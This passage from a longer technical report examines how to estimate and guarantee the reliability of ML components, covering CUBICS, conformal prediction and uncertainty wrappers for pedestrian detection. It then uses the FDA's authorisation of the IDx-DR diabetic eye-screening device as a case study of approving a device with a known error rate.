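If *a* and *b* are both 1, every value of *p* is equally plausible at the start. If the detector then misses 134 of 10,000 people, the estimate of *p* is 135/10,002, or 1.3 per cent.

After 2,995 encounters without a miss, this model gives a 95 per cent probability that *p* is at most one in 1,000. Unlike the confidence level of a random test, this probability is about the particular detector, but the engineer has to justify the prior. A variant called conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's assumptions.

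The coin toss is a poor model of a camera, though. Suppose the 10,000 people in the shadow records were distributed like this:

| Situation | People | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Dry night | 1,700 | 34 | 2% |
| Rainy night | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 134 | 1.3% |

If the company's limit is 2 per cent, the detector passes comfortably, although on rainy nights it misses one person in five.

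### How CUBICS divides up the evidence

CUBICS first splits the operational design domain into situations. The paper's running example has three factors with two values each (rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night), which gives eight situations. Herd and colleagues assume that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation, so the coin-toss model works there even though it fails for the domain as a whole.

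For each situation, the method stores an opinion in the sense of subjective logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps missing evidence visible. An opinion divides a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If the detector found *r* people and missed *s*, then

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

A situation in which the detector found three people out of three gets a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4. For the rainy nights in the table, the uncertainty is only 0.007. The opinion also includes a base rate, the success rate the engineer assumes without any evidence. The expected success rate is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty.

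With a base rate of one half, subjective logic gives the same numbers as the Beta model with *a* and *b* set to 1, so it adds little new statistics here. Herd and colleagues don't claim a new theory. Subjective logic mainly makes it easier to see where data is lacking and to pass the result on to a safety case.

A car's sensors may not identify the situation with certainty. If they indicate an 80 per cent chance of rain and the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. This simple rule blurs the differences between situations that CUBICS is meant to reveal. Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of people in rain and 2 per cent in dry weather, and both conditions are equally common. If the sensors always give one condition 80 per cent and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities are right, the estimates settle at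 about 14 per cent for rain and 8 per cent for dry weather. More data would not correct them. A full Bayesian calculation would take into account that a miss makes rain more likely, but CUBICS sets the weights without using the outcome.

The last step combines the opinions into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Dividing the estimate by situation lets the company change these weights, which it could not do with only the pooled figure of 1.3 per cent. In a rainy city in November, perhaps 50 per cent of encounters happen on dry days, 20 per cent on dry nights and 30 per cent on rainy nights. The detector in the table would then miss almost 7 per cent of people, more than three times the limit.

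Each situation is weighted by its frequency, which CUBICS can calculate by multiplying the frequencies of the situation's parts. This is correct only if the parts are independent. Fog is more common at dawn than at noon, so multiplying the share of fog by the share of dawn would underestimate the frequency of foggy dawns.

### The experiments

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 encounters in the eight situations, with failure rates they had chosen. The method's estimates started almost completely uncertain and moved towards the true rates, but stayed less certain in rare situations. The simulation was a useful check of the program but a weak test of the method, because it satisfied all of the method's assumptions. The simulation also always gave the method the correct situation, so it did not test the divided updates.

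The second experiment used YOLOv12, a widely used object detector, and BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day. The team trained the detector on 70,000 images and counted how many people it found in the 10,000 validation images. These were ordinary test images rather than records from shadow mode.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
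|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detection rates are low partly because a distant, half-hidden person counts as much as someone directly in front of the car. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting misses by severity.

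An assessor should ask for the range of likely detection rates, because the uncertainty figures are easy to misread. The figure of 0.005 for rainy nights looks negligible, but the corresponding Beta distribution gives a 95 per cent probability that the detection rate is between 53 and 63 per cent. For foggy dawns, the range is 10 to 44 per cent.

Herd and colleagues treat foggy dawn as a situation where performance may be adequate but the evidence is thin, which calls for more testing or a restriction on use. That seems too lenient, because even the top of the range is far below the 65 per cent for clear days. A better objection to the figure is that several of the 22 people may appear in the same few images. If the detector misses one member of a group in thick fog, it will probably miss the others, so the 22 people provide less evidence than 22 independent trials would, and the true range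 is wider.

Rain and darkness may be harder than fog for other detectors. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained only on images from clear days, using a different collection of bad-weather images. It reports pedestrian scores, where 1 is perfect, of 0.46 to 0.58 in fog and snow, but only 0.31 to 0.42 in rain and at night.

When Herd and colleagues combined the estimates for all situations, the overall detection rate was again 65.3 per cent, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled estimate. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the factor was between 15 and 25. They argue that pooling hides uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs, but the simple count already reflects both if the images are a random sample of real use. The combined opinion is based on 24,650 observations but is as uncertain as if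 there were about 1,150, probably because of how subjective logic merges opinions. The pooled figure's weakness is instead that it applies to only one mix of conditions.

### Priors and wrong weather labels

The team also varied the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9. The estimate hardly changed for clear days but rose from 22 to 28 per cent for foggy dawns. The base rate matters most when there is almost no data. The validation images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A plain count gives a detection rate of zero, while CUBICS gives 33 per cent with an uncertainty of 0.67. Neither rate is informative, but the engineer can see from the high uncertainty that the CUBICS estimate should not be used.

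Wrong labels are a bigger problem. To simulate weather-sensor errors, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into the records for snowy nights and foggy dawns. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed moderately, but the estimate for foggy dawns was much more sensitive. Moving only 1 per cent of the clear-day evidence adds 42 people to the original 22 in the foggy-dawn records, which by the method's formula raises the estimated detection rate from 25 to 51 per cent.

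The paper concludes that mislabelling mostly makes the situations look alike and does not lead to overconfidence. It also describes the uncertainty as rising with the number of wrong labels. But under the paper's formula, extra observations can only reduce the uncertainty. In this example, the mislabelled observations make the estimate wrong while reducing its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03.

The approach also gets harder as the list of factors grows. Ten factors with three values each produce 59,049 situations, most of which would have little or no data. Old observations never lose weight, so several good years could hide a recent decline, for example after a change of camera supplier. Herd and colleagues propose grouping related situations and giving less weight to old data, but they have not yet tested either idea.

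### Conformal prediction: a set instead of one answer

CUBICS describes how a detector performs over many encounters. A car also needs a measure of how far each new output can be trusted. Conformal prediction addresses this by producing a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a guaranteed average rate.

Suppose a network classifies objects as pedestrians, cyclists, poles or cars, and its developer wants it to give a set of labels that includes the right one 90 per cent of the time. The developer takes 99 labelled images that played no part in training and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right label. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 90th score is 0.8, so the set will include every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. If a new object gets 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.30 for cyclist, 0.10 for pole and 0.05 for car,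 the set is "pedestrian or cyclist". A car designed to be cautious would brake whenever the set includes either of those labels.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a statistics blog, notes that there seem to be no formal requirements on the score. A network with poor probabilities still has the 90 per cent guarantee, but its sets are larger and less useful.

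The 90 per cent is an average over all images. If nine in ten images show daytime scenes, the set could contain the right label in 96 per cent of those and only 36 per cent of the night images, and the average would still be 90. If the car then moves to a route where half the driving is at night, the average falls to 66 per cent, although the network and the threshold have not changed.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for day and night. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) says this gives very strong guarantees but requires a lot of data, because each group needs its own calibration set. With only 19 night images, the guaranteed 90 per cent coverage is an average over many possible sets of 19. About one such set in twenty would give real coverage below 77 per cent. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors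 with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a stricter guarantee for small samples, but it makes the prediction intervals wider.

Another remedy is to reweight the calibration images. If night driving rises from 10 to 50 per cent, each night image should count five times as much as before. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this restores the guarantee if the developer knows the ratio between the old and new frequencies, and if the right answer for a given input has not changed. In practice, the developer has to estimate that ratio. *CS-WCP* (2026), which deals with language models that grade other models' answers, accounts for uncertainty about group sizes in the final sets. The same approach could work for weather.

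### What a guarantee costs at night

Taylor and colleagues tested a related technique, conformal risk control, on a YOLOv8 detector. It sets the detector's confidence threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a budget α. If the detector misses an average share *R* of the objects in *n* calibration images, the threshold must satisfy

(*nR* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The detector was allowed to miss up to 20 per cent of objects. On BDD100K, with a threshold set on clear-day images, it missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Separate thresholds for the night conditions brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for them all and still make progress.

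The results were better on DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 real images of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector missed about 19 per cent of objects in each, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold, it missed 25 per cent of objects in fog and exceeded the budget there in 98 per cent of 200 random splits of the data.

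A budget of 20 per cent is much too generous for an emergency brake, but under the formula, stricter budgets quickly require more data than is available. Even if the detector misses nothing in calibration, the left side is still 1/(*n* + 1), so no lower budget can be guaranteed. According to *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), the BDD100K validation set has 286 images of rainy nights and seven of foggy nights. With those images, the lowest budget a developer could guarantee is 0.35 per cent on rainy nights and 12.5 per cent on foggy nights. To guarantee a budget of one in a million, a developer would need 999,999 calibration images for each condition and a detector that missed nothing in any of them.

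### Uncertainty wrappers: an upper bound for each output

The uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019 at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, treats the network as a black box. It leaves the network's answer unchanged and adds an upper bound on the probability that the answer is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how the wrapper works for a pedestrian detector.

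Engineers first list factors that could make the detector's task harder, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to the pedestrian. An algorithm then builds a decision tree from these factors. The tree might first split the images by whether it is raining and then by whether the pedestrian is more than 15 metres away. Each path ends in a group of images on which the detector has a similar error rate. The engineers count the errors in each group on fresh data and calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. A separate part of the wrapper estimates whether the car is outside the intended conditions, for example by checking its GPS position.

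An undated poster by Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, gives an example in which a network reads three images as a 50 km/h speed limit. At 99.99 per cent confidence, the wrapper's upper bounds on the error probability are 0.2 per cent for one image, 1.7 per cent for another and 100 per cent for the third, so the car should not rely on that third reading at all. A group needs at least 4,601 calibration images without an error to support the 0.2 per cent bound.

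An inspector can read and question the tree, which is hard to do with a neural network's own confidence score. But the tree also creates abrupt jumps in the bound, so moving a pedestrian from 14.9 to 15.1 metres may change it a lot even though the image looks almost the same. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives in a driving simulator. Averaging many trees gave the most promising estimates, but it was slower to compute and harder to interpret.

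Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied the idea to networks that identify types of blood cell. They calibrated the wrappers at 99 per cent confidence and, for one cell type, removed groups with fewer than 200 cells. At that confidence, a group of 200 cells with no errors gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the error rate. The roughly 2.3 million calibration cells came from only 33 donors, and cells from the same person have a lot in common, so the bounds may be too optimistic for a new patient.

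*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. In that comparison, the wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, combining the two worked best.

There is less evidence on how wrappers behave under distribution shift. Their bounds depend on calibration data that represents the intended use, so they are vulnerable to the same changes as conformal prediction. Uncertainty estimates in general are known to become unreliable when the data changes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) warned that calibrated confidence scores can fail under even a mild shift. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) found that methods with accurate estimates on familiar data, including methods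 with theoretical guarantees, became highly overconfident in many realistic cases.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) tests a separate method for detecting such shifts. The method measures how far a batch of new inputs differs from the training data and converts the distance into an estimated error. For a person detector, the estimate was between 0.01 and 0.15 on familiar photographs and between 0.43 and 0.47 on street scenes from another collection. The method clearly distinguished the two sets, but the article does not compare these estimates with the detector's actual errors on the street scenes. Because the method works on batches, it is better suited to detecting that a car has entered a new environment than to catching one strange image.

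### Using the estimates in a safety demonstration

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how such estimates could fit into a safety case. Its example is a network that detects stop signs in Germany and may miss at most 0.2 per cent of them without a warning. To show with 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test of 100,000.

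That test covers only German roads, but a car may cross into France or meet a new design of sign. Nobody can test every case like these, so Kläs and colleagues count all of them as failures. If such cases make up 0.05 per cent of encounters, the network may miss at most 0.15 per cent of signs within its intended conditions.

Warnings help the maker meet the target, because a miss violates it only if the network gives no warning. If a network misses 0.6 per cent of signs but a wrapper flags four in five of those misses, only 0.12 per cent of signs are missed without a warning, and the network meets the target. The maker must also show that the car reacts safely to a warning. SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar images stopped the car from braking, which is the wrong reaction if the object is a person.

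Slowing down is often better than handing over to the driver. If the upper bound on the detector's failure rate in rain is 10 per cent for people more than 15 metres away and 1 per cent for people closer than that, the car can slow down until it can stop within 15 metres. Handing over takes several seconds, so it suits lasting conditions such as fog better than a single doubtful image.

The maker can also exclude fog from the operational design domain and switch the function off when it is foggy. The car must then recognise fog reliably, and Taylor and colleagues report that their camera-based weather estimates failed to isolate it. A maker that keeps the function on could at least declare in the instructions a miss rate for each condition, using figures like those from CUBICS. A buyer in a rainy city would learn far more from these rates than from an average.

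None of these methods provides evidence about situations that nobody has listed. The CUBICS total covers only the situations the engineers defined, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. Even a familiar situation can include cases that differ in important ways. SMIRK had trouble detecting a construction worker in full daylight, whom a list of weather and lighting conditions would have grouped with everybody else under "clear day".

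Counting all unlisted cases as failures is the most cautious approach, but it requires an estimate of how often they occur. Kläs and colleagues note that this estimate usually has to include expert judgement as well as statistics. A rough guess may be good enough for a target failure rate of 0.2 per cent. But for a target of one in a million, the experts would have to be confident that fewer than one encounter in a million involves a situation they had not thought of, and it is hard to see what could justify that confidence.

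Standards bodies are working on common terms and measures. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, a 30-month project with partners from industry and standardisation, contributes to a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223.

### Uncertainty estimates for general-purpose models

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) argue in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* that uncertainty estimates could also help general-purpose models, such as large language models, comply with the AI Act. If such a model becomes part of a high-risk system, its provider must treat wrong answers as a foreseeable risk under Article 9. A confidence value could help detect them. The people who oversee the system, who must be able to interpret its output under Article 14, could use the value to decide which answers to check. The provider could also log it for later analysis, and the model could decline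 to answer when its confidence is low.

This works only if wrong answers get low confidence. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova cite research showing that large language models often assign about equal confidence to right and wrong answers, and they acknowledge that no method guarantees good estimates under distribution shift.

Their "dilemma" is that computation meant to make a model safer can also bring it under stricter rules. The Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, with extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train the same network about five times and measure how much the copies disagree. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train once would then need 1.5 × 10²⁵ and cross the threshold. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova ask whether the law should leave the computation used to estimate uncertainty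 out of the count.

The dilemma seems narrower than they suggest. The largest models are already above the threshold, and another common method runs a single network 10 to 50 times for each answer, which mostly adds computation after training. Conformal prediction and wrappers also need hardly any extra training, but they are hard to calibrate because the developer needs a sample of questions that resembles future use, and people ask a general-purpose model about almost anything.

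## Autonomous diabetic eye screening: approving a device with a known error rate

IDx-DR, a medical device that looks for diabetic eye disease, misses about one in eight of the patients it is supposed to find, whereas the forklift's brake could miss at most about one person in a million. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew the device's error rate when it authorised IDx-DR in April 2018.

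Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some vision to it every year. Treatment works best before patients notice anything wrong, yet fewer than half of patients with diabetes have the eye examinations that guidelines recommend. IDx-DR moves the examination to the family doctor's office, where staff take two photographs of each eye. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls the product LumineticsCore and states on its web page *LumineticsCore* that the result arrives in less than a minute. Patients with "more than mild" disease should see an eye specialist, and the others should return in 12 months. No doctor reads the images, and IDx-DR was the first such autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

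### The pivotal trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. In 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina than the system's images did, and scanned the retina's thickness. At a reading centre in Wisconsin, three experts graded the photographers' pictures by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

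The device's maker paid for the trial, and Abràmoff has a financial interest in the company. To guard against bias, the company froze the software before the trial, and an outside firm blocked the company's access to the system and all results until the data were final.

For 819 participants, the researchers had both an expert grading and an answer from the software. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The share of diseased patients it flags is its sensitivity, and the share of the others it clears is its specificity. The table gives both after a statistical adjustment:

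| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target | Level the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its targets. The estimates did, but the statistical test only had to show that sensitivity was above 75 per cent, and the confidence interval includes values below the 85 per cent target. A device with a true sensitivity of exactly 85 per cent would do at least this well in about one in five trials of this size. A trial would need more than 2,000 people with the disease, over ten times as many as this one had, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a device with a true sensitivity of 87 per cent is above 85.

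The analysis excluded another 73 people who had completed the procedures. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 of them, and the software rejected the images of the other 33. If all 40 gradings had contradicted the software, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7 per cent, still above the level the trial had to rule out.

### How many patients it misses

The number of missed patients depends on how common the disease is. The trial sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar for part of the study, to find enough disease. Among the 500 analysed participants who joined without this selection, 97 had more than mild disease, or about 19 per cent. The table shows what the trial's sensitivity and specificity mean for 1,000 people who get a result:

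| Share with the disease | People with the disease | Missed | Healthy or mild, but referred | Share of referrals with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 6 | 88 | 33% |
| 10% | 100 | 13 | 84 | 51% |
| 20% | 200 | 26 | 74 | 70% |

At 20 per cent prevalence, the confidence interval for sensitivity gives a range of 18 to 36 missed cases. The device has the same sensitivity in every row, but a clinic where few patients have the disease refers far more people to a specialist for each one who needs the referral.

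### Why the FDA accepted the misses

IDx-DR had no predecessor on the market, so it went through the FDA's De Novo route for new kinds of device. In its decision summary, which the software consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, the agency concludes that "the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks" and sets no general limit on errors.

A missed patient is rarely in immediate danger. The device flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also counted swelling that only the scan revealed, the device flagged 47 of 51. Most of the 25 missed patients therefore had moderate disease, and the FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly enough for a later screening to catch these cases.

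This argument depends on the disease getting worse between screenings, so that the damage is easier to see the second time. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software gave 23 of them the same result every time. Such consistency is usually desirable, but it means that if the software misses a patient's disease today, it will probably miss it again tomorrow.

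The FDA also compared the device with existing care. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of the disease, measured against the same grading standard. The evidence for this comparison is weaker than the evidence for the device's own figures, because the trial had no group examined by ophthalmologists.

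Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and half of all patients see a specialist, who detects 73 per cent of the cases examined. The specialist finds 73 of the 200. If everyone is screened with IDx-DR during an ordinary appointment, it flags 174 of the 200. The advantage disappears if fewer than about 42 per cent of those 174 go on to see a specialist. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the rate of follow-up, which the pivotal trial did not measure.

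The FDA worried less about false alarms, because guidelines already recommend a yearly visit to an eye specialist and a needless referral only leads to such a visit. The agency also counted these yearly visits as a safeguard against missed disease. That seems too optimistic, because the people who gain most from the device are those who skip their eye examinations. A negative result might also persuade some others to stop going. The device looks for only one disease, and in the trial it did not refer 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

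The FDA's authorisation set requirements that also apply to later devices of the same type. Makers must test the device under its expected conditions of use, report confidence intervals, and justify any decision to treat several images from one patient as independent. They must also train operators and put the clinical results on the label. The FDA limited IDx-DR to adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy and to one camera model, restrictions that work much like an operational design domain.

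### What clinics have found since

*Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5 per cent of American diabetic patients had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023.

European hospitals have published more detailed results, which show how much the system depends on the way the photographs are taken. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the system on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63 per cent got a result, compared with 96 per cent in the American trial. The German team did not use eye drops to widen the pupils or let operators retake rejected images, whereas the American trial allowed both. Many of the German patients also had known eye disease, a use the FDA had not authorised.

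Patients whose images the software could not analyse were older, averaging 61 years, than those who got a result, who averaged 46. Cataracts, small pupils and existing eye damage also made failure more likely. A clinic that treats "no result" as "no disease" would therefore overlook some of the people at highest risk, which is why, under the FDA's label, doctors should retest or refer anyone without a result. Among the patients who got a result, the software rated the disease too mild in 4.8 per cent and too severe in 41 per cent.

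In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024) reported no missed disease at a Swiss eye hospital. Of the 1,350 patients they followed, 209 had unusable images. Specialists agreed with all 795 negative results, and Riotto and colleagues conclude that clinicians can fully trust them. But the hospital only screened patients whose first examination had shown no retinopathy, and just four turned out to have more than mild disease. The software detected all four, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The result is more informative about retinopathy of any severity, because 127 patients had it and the software flagged them all.

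Sensitivity also depends on the criteria used to define the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded the images by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR detected 91 per cent of cases under one set and 68 per cent under the other. A regulator who requires 85 per cent sensitivity therefore also has to specify the grading scale, as the FDA did.

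Tests of several products on the same images avoid many of these problems. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reviews two large ones. In one, seven unnamed algorithms tested on images from 23,724 US veterans had sensitivities ranging from 51 to 86 per cent. The other, in England, tested eight products with a CE mark, which gave them the legal right to be on the market. They found 84 to 99 per cent of the disease that required referral, and raised false alarms for 4 to 61 per cent of people with no visible retinopathy. A health service choosing between them would learn much more from this comparison than from the CE mark.

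### Does screening save anyone's sight?

There is good evidence that instant results get more people examined. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening completed the eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of those given an ordinary referral. Patients whom the AI flagged were also more likely to go on to specialist care. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a follow-up appointment.

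Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 patients at the Wilmer Eye Institute in Baltimore, comparing those who came through a doctor's referral with those who came through an AI result. African Americans, who are less likely to have yearly eye examinations, made up a larger share of the AI group. The analysis was exploratory, and patients were not randomly assigned to the groups. The lead investigator said that the effect on long-term vision still needs study (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities*, 2026).

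Breast cancer researchers have come closer to measuring harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a reassuring screening result but before the next screening. Some of these are tumours that the earlier screening missed.

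Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, even in a trial this large. The trial still provides evidence about whether patients do better. The IDx-DR trial does not, because it measured agreement with expert readers. Radiologists also kept reading the images in this trial, unlike in the IDx-DR trial.

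An equivalent trial for eye screening would have to follow patients until some of them lost vision, which could take many years. The FDA would have delayed a useful device by waiting for one. But such trials remain very rare, even for products long on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports outcome testing for only three of the cleared devices.

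### Changing the software after approval

The 2017 trial tested one frozen version, which the company has since improved. In its original application, the company had to define how large a change would require a new submission. The update to version 2.3 required one, and the review took 269 days. Innolitics lists a sensitivity of 87.7 per cent for the new version and 87.4 per cent for the old one. The old version's figures match those from the 2017 trial, so the company probably ran the new version on the stored images. That comparison is cheap and fair, but reusing a test set risks leakage.

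A new camera is a bigger change. The company ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023 for a version that works with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*).

Since a change to US law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a device's future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. A plan for an eye-screening device might allow the company to release a version retrained on images from new clinics, provided that it reaches a stated sensitivity and specificity on new patients. A new use, such as screening for glaucoma, would normally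 still need a separate submission.

These plans help because a maker who faces a nine-month review may otherwise leave a known weakness in place, but their value depends on the size of the test. With 198 diseased patients, a 95 per cent interval for sensitivity is about nine percentage points wide, so a plan that allowed such a small test could let through a series of slightly worse versions. Each new version should also have to match both the originally approved version and its immediate predecessor.

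In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering the whole product life cycle. It recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant patient groups, and explain how they will monitor the device in use.

Monitoring a device like IDx-DR is difficult because a patient whose disease it misses goes home and nobody checks the image. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but a patient who loses vision three years later may never connect the loss with the screening. One remedy is to have people review a random tenth of the negative results, a model that researchers evaluated in the English screening programme.

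In the example with 20 per cent prevalence, 1,000 screened patients produce about 750 negative results, and checking 75 of them would reveal about three missed cases. If sensitivity fell to 80 per cent, the check would reveal about four, so a single clinic would not notice the change. Across 100 such clinics, the total found would rise from about 260 to 400, which is hard to overlook. Someone therefore has to pool the results, and the maker or a national screening programme is much better placed to do this than a family doctor.

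### What recalls show

Most AI devices reach the US market with less evidence than IDx-DR had. They use the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Later eye-screening products can use this route too, with IDx-DR as the comparison.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues asked whether devices with less evidence are recalled more often. In November 2024 they matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database. They also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device mentioned a prospective trial, a test on existing data or no clinical validation.

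Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which were caused by diagnostic or measurement errors. After adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies.

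Lee and colleagues also found that 43 per cent of the recall events happened within a year of clearance. This figure partly reflects how new the devices were, since a device cleared in 2023 could not have reached its fifth year by 2024. Their survival analysis, which allows for this, still suggests that recalls were more frequent in the first year. About 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall in that year, and another 4.8 per cent did over the next four years.

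*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalls among 903 devices, and only 13 of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recalls, and that few devices had been formally withdrawn from the market.

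These recall figures do not measure harm to patients. A recall can be a software correction that a company makes before anyone is hurt, while a device that misses disease without anyone noticing may never be recalled. A company that monitors its products carefully will also find more faults to correct. Large companies probably have more units in use, which gives faults more chances to appear, and the analysis did not adjust for that. The analysis also cannot show that a clinical trial would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run trials may be more careful in other ways. The association is a good reason to ask for more evidence before sale, but a lack of recalls does not prove that a product is safe.

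### The European route

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 similarly requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety. The manufacturer must support this with a clinical evaluation and keep updating it with data from the device's use. Neither the regulation nor the FDA sets a general limit on missed diagnoses.

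The main difference in Europe is that a notified body, chosen and paid by the maker, assesses all but the lowest-risk devices. Software that informs diagnosis is normally in class IIa, the lowest class that always needs a notified body, but it belongs in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. According to Hunfeld and colleagues, IDx-DR has its CE mark in class IIa. An examiner could reasonably argue for a higher class, since untreated retinopathy can cause permanent blindness. For class IIa devices, the regulation does not require a public summary of the clinical evidence like the one the FDA released, so a European clinic may have to ask the maker for it.

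A device that contains AI and needs assessment by a notified body will usually be high-risk under the AI Act. In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board published joint guidance on how the Act applies alongside the medical device rules. Makers can keep one set of technical documents and one quality system for both. The AI Act adds more specific duties on data, logging and human oversight, which the guidance treats as complementing the device rules. The Act also has its own version of a change control plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications and need no new assessment.

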